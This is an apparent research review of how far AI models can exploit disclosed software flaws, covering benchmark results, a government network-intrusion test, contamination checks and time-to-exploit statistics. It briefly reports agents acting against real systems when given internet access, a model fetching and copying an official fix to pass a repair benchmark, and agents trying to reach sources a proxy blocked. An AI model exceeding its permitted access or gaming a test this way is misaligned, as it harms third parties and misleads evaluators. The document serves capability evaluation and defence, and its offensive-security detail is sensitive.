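|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

(The researchers switched the protections on only for cases that a model had already solved without them.)

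Given the same details, Mythos Preview solved more than ten times as many cases as Opus 4.6. The effect of capability looks modest in percentage points, at 17% against 2%, because most cases were never solved by any model and some of the flaws may not be exploitable. Across all runs, including some longer ones, the models solved 239 cases.

Extending the time limit to six hours didn't close the gap. Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 successes within the first half hour, while Mythos Preview kept adding more well past two hours. The results don't measure skill alone. Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.6 partly because it often stopped early after concluding that no exploit was possible, and GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the tasks.

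ExploitGym lets researchers supply or withhold the description, the proof of concept and the patch independently, so they could measure the effect of each piece of information separately. The published results cover only the default setting, so for now they add only to the evidence on capability.

The results give indirect evidence of how much the models depend on the information they are given. In 90 of its 210 successes, GPT-5.5 got in through a flaw other than the one it had been studying, and Mythos Preview did so in 69 of 226. Usually the model came across a more useful flaw nearby while examining the first. Less often, it gave up on the first flaw and searched the program afresh. Not all of these were independent discoveries, because the details provided had often led the model to the right area, and it may have remembered published flaws in the old software versions used. Still, a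 model that can find a better flaw than the one in its instructions depends less on having the right description.

Later scores are higher but hard to compare with these. CyberMaterial reports 39.5% on ExploitGym for an updated version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to selected defenders, up from 25.95% for the preview version. OpenAI reports 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra. The ordinary GPT-5.5 solved 13% of cases in the original study, or 23% if any route counts, so OpenAI may have used different settings or scoring.

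### Removing part of the information

*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a full two-by-two test. It used 100 Linux kernel flaws that security researchers had already exploited for a Google reward programme. For each flaw, an agent without internet access received the patch and had up to ten hours to write a program that used the flaw to crash the kernel.

A Linux patch normally comes with a commit message, in which the programmer explains the change. Pu and colleagues reran the whole test without these messages, leaving only the code changes. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max at its highest reasoning setting and GPT-5.1 Codex at a medium one.

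| | Patch with message | Patch without message | Information effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, highest setting | 56% | 39% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.1 Codex, medium setting | 47% | 36% | 11 points |
| Capability effect | 9 points | 3 points | |

In this test, adding a few sentences of explanation improved results more than switching to the better model. This is consistent with the large capability effects in the other studies, because the two models are closely related and the task ends once the model triggers a crash. If the test had compared Opus 4.5 with Mythos Preview, the difference in capability would probably have mattered more than the explanation.

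The evidence is also stronger for the information effects than for the capability effects. The stronger model succeeded on 23 flaws only when the message was present and on 6 only when it was missing, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Its 9-point lead over the weaker model could be due to chance, since it scored 52% when Pu and colleagues repeated the test.

How much a message helped depended on what the programmer had written. Thirteen messages gave no sign that the patch fixed a problem anyone could trigger, and removing them made almost no difference. In 79 cases the programmer acknowledged the problem without explaining how to trigger it, and removing those messages lowered the stronger model's score by 19 points. The remaining eight messages included steps for triggering the problem. Removing them lowered the score by 25 points, though eight cases are too few to draw a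 firm conclusion from the larger drop.

Tools made little difference by comparison. Removing the debugger, a program for inspecting the kernel as it runs, lowered the stronger model's score by one point and did not change the weaker model's.

Pu and colleagues also checked the effect of the knowledge cutoff, which was 30 September 2024 for both models. Of the 100 flaws, 42 were patched after that date.

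| | Flaws patched before the cutoff | Flaws patched after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, highest setting | 34 of 58 (59%) | 22 of 42 (52%) |
| GPT-5.1 Codex, medium setting | 28 of 58 (48%) | 19 of 42 (45%) |

Neither difference is statistically significant. With groups this small, the tests could have missed a fairly large effect, but the result agrees with the Windows results in the Anthropic study. A model given the patch seems to do only slightly worse when its training data didn't cover the flaw.

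A patch is much more useful to an attacker with a good model than to one with older tools. Attackers could use patches automatically before language models were good at it. SyzDirect, for example, takes a patch and tries enormous numbers of inputs to reach the changed code. It triggered 42 of 100 flaws in a different set, taking almost 12 hours on average when it succeeded. Pu and colleagues could rebuild 85 of those 100 flaws, and the stronger model crashed the kernel with 57 of them, in an average of 17 minutes.

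A patch can also mislead the agent. Pu and colleagues examined 13 flaws on which the agent had failed in every setting, and in eight of them it had misunderstood the cause. In one, both the code change and the message concerned one kind of object in the kernel's memory, but the damage occurred in another kind, which the agent never looked at. Flaws that depend on precise timing were also harder. The stronger model succeeded on 29% of those, against 64% of the rest, and in some cases it understood the flaw but couldn't get the timing right.

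### Attacks without a disclosed flaw

All of these tests begin with a flaw that somebody else has found. The strongest models can now succeed at some attacks without one.

A small test at Anthropic used smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues chose 12 contracts whose exploits came to light after 1 January 2026, the latest knowledge cutoff of any model in the test. The models had to find each flaw themselves and then steal the money in a simulation, with eight attempts per contract. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million. No other model exploited every contract, and the next best took about $20 million. The models knew that each contract contained a flaw, which a real attacker usually doesn't, but the cutoff did not protect these contracts from Mythos Preview even though nobody had described the flaws to it.

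A harder case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its earlier test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network. In April 2026, the institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and the testers had left a route through it for models to find. The institute then spent five months on a harder test, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted route, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

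GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had disabled the safeguards on all three models. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

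Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that internet access was off throughout, so the models could act on the simulated network but read nothing beyond it. The AI Security Institute had allowed internet access in an earlier cyber evaluation, to match the tools an attacker would have, and in a small number of runs agents used it to act against real systems. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* explains that the institute then paused its riskiest tests and tightened its controls on internet access.

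All the information GPT-6.2 Astra had during the test therefore came from its training or from the network itself. It may have used training data about published flaws in the kinds of software on that network. However, the institute reports that both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, original research that it had not seen in its simulated networks before.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs without web access, so a live connection could have added very little to its success rate. Twelve out of 12 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%, which limits the information effect on this network to 26 points at most. A connection might still have saved time or money. The capability effect between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra was 100 points without any outside information, although the institute notes that the older model might have succeeded with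 more time, more computation or different instructions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation for OpenAI, also found a wide gap between the same two generations. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

The result doesn't extend to every kind of attack. The models could use any way into Zero Energy, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who must exploit the particular flaw fixed by last week's patch. No security team was watching the network, which was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A set-up error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after a first successful break-in. The institute plans to test starts from outside and inside the network separately in the next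 version.

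## Checking whether a result came from memory, search or reasoning

A model can succeed on a test by remembering the answer from its training, looking it up during the test, or working it out. A result is contaminated if it is inflated because the answer was in the training data or could be looked up during the test. Search and reasoning may help with a flaw disclosed last week, but memory can't. GPT-6.2 Astra had no internet access, so it can't have looked up a way into Zero Energy, but it may have remembered something useful from its training.

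If a model remembers a flaw or can look it up, the condition meant to withhold that information fails to, and the information effect comes out too small. If the stronger model also has the later cutoff, it may remember more of the test than the weaker one, making the capability effect come out too large. An evaluator can catch most of this contamination with five checks, starting with the one that takes the least work.

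### Compare the dates

The first check is to compare the date each flaw became public with each model's documented knowledge cutoff, because a flaw made public after the cutoff should not be in the training data. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this for KEX-bench, a test of 45 tasks built from 40 known flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels.

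| Model | Documented cutoff | Flaws published after it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.3-Codex | 31 August 2025 | 1 each |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | May 2025 | 1 each |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | January 2025 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | none | unknown |

Only three distinct flaws came after any model's cutoff. Because some models ran in more than one agent program, these flaws produced 16 results in each setting, but those results are still evidence about only three flaws. Thirteen of the 16 were on Windows tasks, which the models solved less often than Linux tasks overall (15% versus 29% when given a proof of concept). Jang and colleagues therefore published the counts but did not pool them into a before-and-after comparison. That seems right, since a model that failed on all three new flaws could still have a true success rate as high as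 71%.

A missing cutoff date is one sign that this check has failed. KEX-bench leaves Kimi K2.5 unclassified for that reason. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter approach to GLM-5.2, also without a cutoff date, and assumes that it might have seen anything published before the test began. Another sign is a flaw that became public before its CVE record, for instance through a fix in an open code repository. The date that matters is when the flaw first became public. A margin of a few months is also sensible, given how far measured cutoffs can differ from stated ones.

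KEX-bench also measures the effect of giving a model more information. Every task includes a description and the patch, and one of the two settings adds a proof of concept. With the proof of concept, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 31 of the 45 tasks instead of 15, a gain of 36 percentage points, while Haiku 4.5 in the same agent program solved none in either setting. Contamination makes the gain harder to interpret, because nearly all the flaws were public before the models' cutoffs and Opus 4.6 may already have seen some of the proofs of concept in training. If so, the 36 points are an underestimate of the effect.

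A model can't pass this test by recall alone, however. The program that checks for success picks a new target in the computer's memory for each run, so an exploit aimed at an old target fails. Across all models, 382 of 495 attempts failed even with the proof of concept supplied.

### Cut the network connection

Telling an agent not to search, or removing its search tool, doesn't close its network connection. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) reviews 13 benchmarks and datasets for testing how well models repair flaws, and none of them enforces network-level isolation. This criticism applies to the five that involve agents, since the others don't define what an agent may do. Of those five, two restrict the agent to a few tools, two leave network access up to whoever runs the test, and one has default settings that permit outgoing connections.

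In one of their own tests, Le and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an old flaw to repair and left the agent program's web tools on, as they are by default. After reading the description, the agent made four web requests, the last of which fetched the official fix. It then submitted a patch that passed every test and cited the page it had copied. Judged by the score alone, the repair would have looked successful. Switching off the web tools would not have been enough to prevent this, because an agent with a command line can often download files without them.

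Commercial models are harder to isolate because the test computer has to stay connected to the model's provider. Zhang and colleagues sent their agents' traffic through a proxy, a program that can refuse connections, but the models' built-in web search did not pass through it. An evaluator has to switch off the provider's search separately and block network connections to anywhere except the provider. Isolation has failed if the network log shows any other successful connection or the transcript contains text from a web page.

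The proxy was still useful. Under restricted access, agents tried to reach public source code in at least 15 of their 61 successful runs, and the proxy blocked every attempt.

### Remove the fix from the files

Open-source projects keep a history of every change to their code. If an evaluator downloads the whole project and goes back to the version with the flaw, the history usually still contains the later fix. An agent being tested on attacks then has access to the patch, even in a condition meant to supply no information.

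Six of the 13 benchmarks and datasets that Le and colleagues reviewed keep the full history. A seventh, PatchAgent, removes the history from the copy it patches but not from the copy the agent reads.

Deleting only the later changes may not stop an agent from finding a fix in the project's history. In one demonstration, the agent read in the description that the flaw was the return of an older bug. It searched the history for that bug, found how the developers had fixed it, and followed that fix almost line by line. A human developer would sensibly do the same, so this is hardly cheating. Le and colleagues normally delete the entire history and start a new one that contains only the flawed version.

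The answer can also be in the test's own files. An early version of their software let the agent read the folder that held the official fix. When they recreated this mistake, the agent's first six actions were all in that folder, and its code changes were identical to the official ones. They estimate that such mistakes affected about 5% of cases in a full run.

An exact match with the official fix is an obvious sign that the agent may have remembered the fix or found it through search, but it isn't proof. Many fixes change only a few lines, and two competent programmers might write the same ones. The evaluator has to look at what the agent read before it wrote the fix.

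### Read the transcripts

Zhang and colleagues audited their transcripts this way. MobileCybench tests whether agents can attack 13 Android applications. Agents succeeded in 124 of 500 runs.

| What the agent did | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Tried to fetch a web page | 28 |
| Fetched at least one page | 13 |
| Looked up an advisory or a database of flaws | 4 |
| Named a specific catalogue entry | 6 |

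Ten transcripts were missing, so the true numbers may be higher.

All four advisory lookups concerned ownCloud, a file-storage application that the researchers had paired with server software from July 2022. The agents exploited an ownCloud flaw that became public in November 2023, more than two years before the February 2026 cutoff of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. The models could have remembered the flaw as well as looked it up, and a transcript can't show how much memory and search each contributed. Zhang and colleagues count these runs as evidence that the agents can build an exploit, but not that they can discover a flaw.

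The evidence for reasoning is much stronger for Home Assistant, a home-automation application. An agent running on GPT-5.5 exploited a flaw in it that nobody had publicly reported. The agent's transcript shows that it fetched application source code but no advisory, so it almost certainly worked out the flaw from the code.

Agents exploited 19 flaws in MobileCybench, and the project itself had been the first to report all of them except the one in ownCloud. Unreported flaws are the best protection against both memory and search, but they take a lot of work to find and become less useful as the reports become public.

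An audit that finds no lookups in a transcript doesn't prove that the model reasoned its way to the answer, because the model may have remembered it. In *VEX-BENCH*, Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) tested for memory directly. VEX-Bench is a defensive test in which an agent decides whether a known flaw in a software component affects a larger program that uses it. Its 75 cases come from public pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program with discussion attached. The researchers took 19 of these pull requests from before the knowledge cutoffs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and asked each model to continue the text without web access.

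None of the 38 attempts reproduced text that the model hadn't just been shown. The one exact match repeated the title in the question. This is reassuring but fairly weak evidence, because six attempts produced a refusal or no answer, and a model can know about a flaw without being able to recite a page about it.

For the main test, Shi and colleagues allowed web access and protected the answers instead. The agent receives only the number of a catalogue entry, so it has to find out what the flaw is. Security experts decided by hand whether each program was affected, taking about half an hour per case, and the pull requests don't contain their verdicts. An agent can therefore look up the flaw but not the verdict. This method works well for questions of judgement but would be less reliable for exploits, because someone may publish a working one at any time.

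### Compare flaws of equal difficulty

If enough flaws fall on each side of a model's cutoff, an evaluator can compare its results on the old ones and the new ones. A lower score on the new ones suggests memory, but there are other explanations. Suppose a model attempts 40 flaws from before its cutoff and 40 from after it, with these invented results:

| | Old flaws solved | New flaws solved |
|---|---|---|
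| Linux | 15 of 30 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Windows | 1 of 10 (10%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Total | 16 of 40 (40%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |

The model did equally well on old and new flaws within each platform. The totals differ by 20 percentage points only because the new set contains more Windows flaws. Pooling KEX-bench's results could likewise have made it look as if memory had helped the model.

Now suppose the evaluator tests only Linux flaws and the model solves 50% of the old ones and 30% of the new ones. Platform can't explain this gap, but the new flaws might be harder. To separate difficulty from memory, the evaluator needs a second model whose cutoff is earlier than both sets. This model can't remember either set, so its own gap measures difficulty:

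memory effect ≈ (old − new, for the model that may remember the old flaws) − (old − new, for the model that can remember neither)

If the second model solves 35% of the old flaws and 15% of the new ones, its gap is also 20 points, and difficulty explains the first model's whole gap. If it solves 25% of each, the sets are equally hard and memory is the likely explanation. The second model must be able to solve a reasonable share of the flaws, because a model that fails at almost everything will show almost no gap even if one set is harder.

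This comparison is missing from OpenAI's ExploitBench results, where GPT-6 Astra did much worse on recent flaws than on the original ones. Models old enough to have none of the original flaws in their training data may be too weak to help. An alternative is to wait for a model whose training data covers both sets. If that model still did much worse on the newer flaws, those flaws would probably just be harder.

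### When isolation hides ability

Testing a model without internet access, on flaws published after its cutoff, shows what it can work out from the material it receives. Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *AXE*, tested a system running on GPT-4o against the 40 web flaws in CVE-Bench. The model's documented cutoff is October 2023, before any of the flaws became public, and the agents had no internet access. When given the source code, the type of weakness and its location, the system exploited 12 of the 40 flaws within five tries. A reduced version without this material, and without the component that reads source code, exploited 4.

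The full system solved the same four flaws and eight more, a gain of 20 percentage points that would occur by chance less than once in 100 times. Memory and search are both unlikely to explain the gain, so this is one of the cleaner measurements of the effect of information.

Sajadi and colleagues object to the evaluation of PenForge, another system tested on the same flaws. PenForge used a newer model whose training continued after the flaws became public, and it let its agent retrieve material from the internet. Its developers also did not release complete records of the runs. These are good reasons not to treat PenForge's results as a measure of reasoning. But attackers can also use newer models and search the web, so PenForge's test conditions may be closer to those of a real attack.

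A test without internet access can understate what a model with search can do. An attacker would begin by reading about a newly disclosed flaw, while an isolated model may fail only because it lacks a detail that anyone could find online in a minute. Rohlf objected that public exploits were available for most of the flaws in the 2024 GPT-4 study. That objection is a reason to test models both with and without search.

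Faults in the test software can also lower scores. Le and colleagues found that each command in some of their runs took about two minutes too long because the agent program was trying to consult a second model that their set-up didn't connect to. An evaluator could easily have mistaken the resulting timeouts for a lack of ability. In one full run, tests that the agent had written clashed with the official tests in about 32% of cases, which could make a correct repair count as a failure.

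Refusals are another cause of failure. In MobileCybench, Claude Opus 5 refused at some point in 42 of the 99 runs with a transcript, although Anthropic had approved the account for security work. Evaluators need to examine failures as closely as they usually examine successes for signs of contamination.

No public study appears to run the same model on the same post-cutoff flaws with and without web search. In MobileCybench, agents succeeded in 28.8% of cases with restricted network access and 32.8% with open access. But the open setting also gave them the application's source code, so the four-point difference can't be attributed to search. VEX-Bench allowed web access throughout its main test, and Anthropic's n-day study allowed none. AXE and PenForge used the same flaws but different models and software.

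The missing experiment would not need to be very large. Suppose a model exploited 25% of all the flaws tested only with search, and 5% only without it. About 60 flaws, each attempted with and without search, would usually be enough to detect that 20-point gain. *Patch-to-PoC* and CVE-Bench each already have about 40 flaws from after the knowledge cutoff of a model tested on them.

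## Measuring the time between disclosure, attack and patching

Tests can show whether a model can use a newly disclosed flaw. How much that matters in practice depends on how soon attackers start using new flaws and how long their targets go without the patch. Several organisations publish figures for time to exploit, the time between a flaw's disclosure or patch and its first known use in an attack. Their averages for 2025 range from minus seven days to 120 days. They vary mostly because the organisations measure between different events and count different flaws.

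### What each figure measures

*M-Trends 2026* gives the lowest figure, an estimated mean of minus seven days (Kutscher, 2026). The report comes from Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins. The count starts when the software's maker releases a patch, so a negative number means the attack came before the patch.

The *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) from the security company Rapid7 measures the time from a flaw's publication to its addition to the public list of known exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. This figure covers only flaws with a severity score of at least 7 out of 10. Rapid7's later quarterly figure, reported in Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026), measures the time from public disclosure to exploitation instead.

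VulnCheck, another security company, keeps a much longer list of exploited flaws. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) measures the time from the appearance of the CVE record to the first evidence of an attack. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) continues the series to the end of June.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Flaws counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
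| Kutscher | Release of the patch | First exploitation | Exploited flaws, 2025 | Mean of −7 days (estimate) |
| Rapid7 | Publication | Listing by CISA | Severe flaws published in 2025 and later listed | Median of 5.0 days, mean of 28.5 |
| VulnCheck | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation | 884 flaws first seen exploited in 2025 | Median of 120 days |
| VulnCheck | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation | 495 flaws first seen exploited in January to June 2026 | Median of 80 days |
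| Pogorelec | Public disclosure | Exploitation | Severe flaws, July to September 2026 (43 newly exploited) | Average of 3 days |

The choice of flaws probably affects the measured times as much as the choice of dates does. For 2025, VulnCheck listed 884 flaws, CISA added 245 to its list, and Rapid7's narrower count had 146. Google recorded only 127, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). VulnCheck's list includes many flaws in cameras and WordPress plug-ins, for which evidence of an attack may appear years after disclosure. A short list of severe flaws in widely used business software will tend to show faster attacks.

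Another widely repeated figure, a median of under 24 hours, comes from Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2026. Blake (2026), in *AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds*, describes it in one place as the time from discovery to "weaponization" and in another as the time from discovery to "active exploitation". These are different events, because an exploit can exist for weeks before anyone uses it, and some are never used. Both periods start at discovery, which normally comes before disclosure, so the figure doesn't measure how quickly attackers respond to public information and doesn't belong in the same series as the others.

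### How a mean falls below zero

A mean of minus seven days combines zero-days, which all count as negative, with n-days, which count as positive, so it doesn't imply that attackers usually have an exploit a week before the patch.

Suppose that attackers use ten flaws in a year. Six are zero-days, first attacked 25 days before the patch, and four are n-days, first attacked 35 days after it:

(6 × −25 + 4 × 35) ÷ 10 = −1 day

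The next year, seven of the ten are zero-days:

(7 × −25 + 3 × 35) ÷ 10 = −7 days

These invented numbers reproduce the change in Google's figures, from minus one day in 2024 to minus seven in 2025, although nobody in the example works faster. Users still have five weeks to install the patch for each n-day before the first attack.

Zero-days seem to make up most of the flaws Google counts. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 for 2025, up from 78 the year before. If all 90 are among the 127 exploited flaws in Google's later count, they are about 71% of the total. The negative mean is therefore unsurprising, and it is a poor guide to the speed of attacks that begin with a published patch. A model's access to recent information matters most for those attacks.

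*The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) treats the same series as a median, which would mean that attackers exploited more than half of the flaws before the patch. That may be true of Google's sample, but a negative mean doesn't establish it, because a few zero-days that went unnoticed for a year would be enough to pull the mean below zero.

VulnCheck's most quoted figure has a similar problem, because it is based on the date of the CVE record, and a maker may publish a patch or advisory some time before that. Garrity found that attackers had used 28.96% of the 884 flaws on or before the day the record appeared, up from 23.6% in 2024. Infosecurity Magazine reported this as attacks before disclosure in the headline of *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), but Garrity cautions that flaws exploited on the day of the record are not all zero-days. VulnCheck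 itself published the CVE records for 81 of the 884 flaws, and some of those records may exist only because somebody noticed an attack on a flaw that had never received a CVE number.

The headline also omits the word "exploited". The 29% is a share of the flaws that attackers used, not of all flaws.

### Flaws that nobody attacks and attacks that nobody notices

Attackers appear never to use the great majority of flaws. Markovic reports that Google saw attackers exploit 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, or about one in 431. Disclosed flaws as a whole therefore have no finite median time to exploit. Every average in the table describes only the small group that attackers chose, often because those flaws were easy to use. Of the 43 newly exploited flaws in Rapid7's quarterly figures, 34 required neither a login nor any action by a user.

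Some flaws are missing from CISA's list only because not enough time has passed for them to be added. Rapid7's mean time from publication to listing fell from 61.0 days for flaws published in 2024 to 28.5 for those published in 2025, and the median fell from 8.5 to 5.0. If Rapid7 counted both groups at the same time in early 2026, the 2024 flaws had a year longer to reach the list. Late additions would raise the 2024 average, while equally slow cases from 2025 would not yet appear. This could explain part of the fall, especially in the mean, which a few very late additions can change greatly.

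Delays in detection, by contrast, make attacks look slower than they were. CISA lists a flaw when it has evidence of exploitation, which may be well after the first attack, and Garrity found that VulnCheck had earlier evidence in most cases, sometimes by months or years. Rapid7's five-day median therefore includes the time that investigators and CISA took to act, and it would fall if CISA became quicker, even if attackers didn't. Better detection can also make attacks look slower. VulnCheck gained a large new source of reports in 2025 and began running its own decoy machines, and both may have revealed previously unnoticed attacks on old flaws.

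Even an accurate date for the first attack can be a poor guide to what most attackers do. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patch and three more did so after it. The flaw counts as a zero-day in time-to-exploit figures, although the later groups could have read the patch. Google saw one group exploit a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of disclosure and five more do so within seven. Controls on fresh information might have affected all six groups, but the time to exploit depends only on the first.

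### Did AI cause the fall?

Most of the fall in Google's series came too early for AI to be the cause. *The find-fix asymmetry* gives the earlier figures as 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 44 in 2020, 32 in 2021 and 2022, and 5 in 2023. Of the 70-day decline to 2025, 58 days had therefore occurred by 2023. The study that showed GPT-4 exploiting known flaws appeared in April 2024. At most 12 days of the decline fall in the period when a publicly available model is known to have had that ability, and a slightly higher share of zero-days could account for half of those.

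Evidence from 2025 doesn't suggest a large effect either. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which "breaches were the direct result of AI". Garrity found the timing of attacks "highly consistent" with 2024. Rapid7 thinks AI contributed to the acceleration, but also points to criminals who specialise in selling access to company networks, so that other groups don't have to break in themselves.

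The evidence for AI's role is stronger in 2026. In Google's data, exploited flaws rose from 10.6 a month in 2025 to 17.6 a month between January and August 2026, while zero-days rose from about 8 a month to 11. Assuming again that the totals include the zero-days, n-days more than doubled, from roughly 2.6 a month to 6.6, and account for about four of the seven extra flaws a month.

VulnCheck's data show a similar change, though its summary emphasises that early exploitation has been steady.

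| Age of the flaw when first seen exploited | 2025 (12 months) | 2026 (first 6 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet published, or published that day | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

In six months of 2026, attackers first used 75 flaws between one day and one month after the flaws were published, nearly as many as in all of 2025. The rate rose by 88%, far too much to be due to chance. Attacks on or before publication day became slightly less frequent, so the total through the first month after publication changed much less. This is roughly the pattern to expect if models were helping attackers turn published patches into exploits.

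The 88% increase has other possible explanations. Attackers had many more flaws to choose from. Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) reports that the number of CVE records grew 49% over the year to mid-2026, which alone could account for more than half of the increase. Flaws in website software such as WordPress also made up an unusually large share of VulnCheck's list. AI may have contributed indirectly by helping defenders find and publish more flaws, but that is different from helping attackers exploit them.

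Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. However, in the passage that Markovic quotes, it says only that "it is possible" this is because attackers use models to analyse patches.

Rapid7 is more sceptical. AI played an operational part in 8% of the threat reports it tracked between July and September 2026, and its vice president of intelligence, Christiaan Beek, told Pogorelec that an explosion in AI-driven exploitation "hasn't materialized". The 8% is probably too low, though, because attackers who give a patch to a model do so on their own computers, which leaves no sign on the victim's. More recently, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that investigators had found an AI framework that exploited patched flaws without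 human input, which also goes against Beek's claim.

AI probably caused little of the fall up to 2025 and some of the growth in n-day attacks since. The best test would be to compare the time from patch to first attack, for n-days alone, between similar flaws from before and after the spring of 2026, but nobody has published those figures.

### How much of a fleet is still exposed

Patching is much slower than the attacks that these figures describe. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports that the credit-rating agency Moody's found a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using. The median was 107 days for flaws with no known exploitation, so evidence of attacks speeds up patching by only about three weeks. The data, from the security-ratings company Bitsight, date from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed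 over the previous two years. Patching may have become faster since, but *The find-fix asymmetry* shows that another company's averages for serious flaws were about 48 to 76 days and changed little over several years.

Suppose an organisation with a large fleet of computers patches at the pace Moody's found, and that each unpatched computer has the same chance of receiving the patch on any given day. The share still exposed *t* days after disclosure is then:

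share exposed = 0.5^(*t* ÷ 87)

A tightly managed fleet, by contrast, offers the update to devices at an even pace, reaching 90% of them by day 7, and forces any still unpatched to restart on day 11. Its share of exposed devices depends on whether people install the update as soon as they receive it or wait for the forced restart.

| A working exploit exists after | Fleet with an 87-day median | Tightly managed fleet |
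|---|---|---|
| Six hours | 99.8% exposed | 97 to 100% |
| Four days | 97% | 49 to 100% |
| Thirty days | 79% | Close to 0% |

Claude Mythos Preview needed roughly six hours to write proofs of concept for 18 Windows patches, and Google saw an attack on the BeyondTrust flaw after four days. In the slow fleet, the share of unpatched computers differs by only three percentage points between those two times, and even an attacker who needs thirty days would find nearly four-fifths of the computers unpatched. A delay helps the tightly managed fleet far more, because almost all of its computers are patched after day 11. A control that slows attackers by a few weeks would therefore mostly protect organisations that already patch quickly.

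The 79% depends on assuming a steady pace of patching. Real organisations often patch many machines in one maintenance period and then leave a few unpatched for years. Whatever the pattern, a fleet with an 87-day median has at least half of its computers exposed on day 30. Applying Moody's median to a single fleet is only an approximation, because the median describes how long flaws stay open across many organisations, not across the computers of one.

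The share of systems still exposed matters most to someone attacking as many as possible. Someone trying to break into one company may need only a single unpatched computer, and a company with many computers will usually still have one long after it has patched most of the others.

### What a six-month-old cutoff misses

The same patching curve can be used to estimate how much a knowledge cutoff limits a model that has no search tool and no documents from its user. A model whose cutoff was 182 days ago may know about flaws disclosed before then, and some systems still lack the patches for them.

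With an 87-day median, a flaw that became public 182 days ago is still present on 0.5^(182 ÷ 87), or 23%, of the systems that had it. If the same number of flaws become public every day and each affects the same number of systems, then flaws older than the cutoff also make up 23% of all unpatched copies, and newer ones make up 77%.

| Age of the model's cutoff | Unpatched copies of flaws it may know | Unpatched copies of flaws it can't know |
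|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 48% | 52% |
| 6 months | 23% | 77% |
| 12 months | 5% | 95% |

On these assumptions, an isolated model loses most of its useful knowledge of specific flaws within a few months of its cutoff. The true share of older flaws could be higher, because some systems never receive a patch, while under the formula nearly all eventually do. It could also be lower, because disclosures doubled between January and August 2026, which increased the number of recent flaws.

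### The share of attacks on old flaws

Attackers don't choose at random among unpatched flaws, so the age of the flaws they use matters more than this estimate. VulnCheck found that 30% of the flaws first seen in attacks in the first half of 2026 had been public for more than a year. The median age was 80 days, so at most half were older than six months. A model with a six-month-old cutoff could therefore have learned about 30% to 50% of these flaws in training.

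The remaining 50 to 70% were too recent for the model to know. They include the 23% that attackers used on or before publication day, when there was often little public information to find. The other 27 to 47% were public when the attacks began, so a search tool or a patch supplied by the user could have made up for the cutoff. This share is an upper limit on how much access to newer information can matter for the first known attack on a flaw, because a capable model might find some of these flaws unaided.

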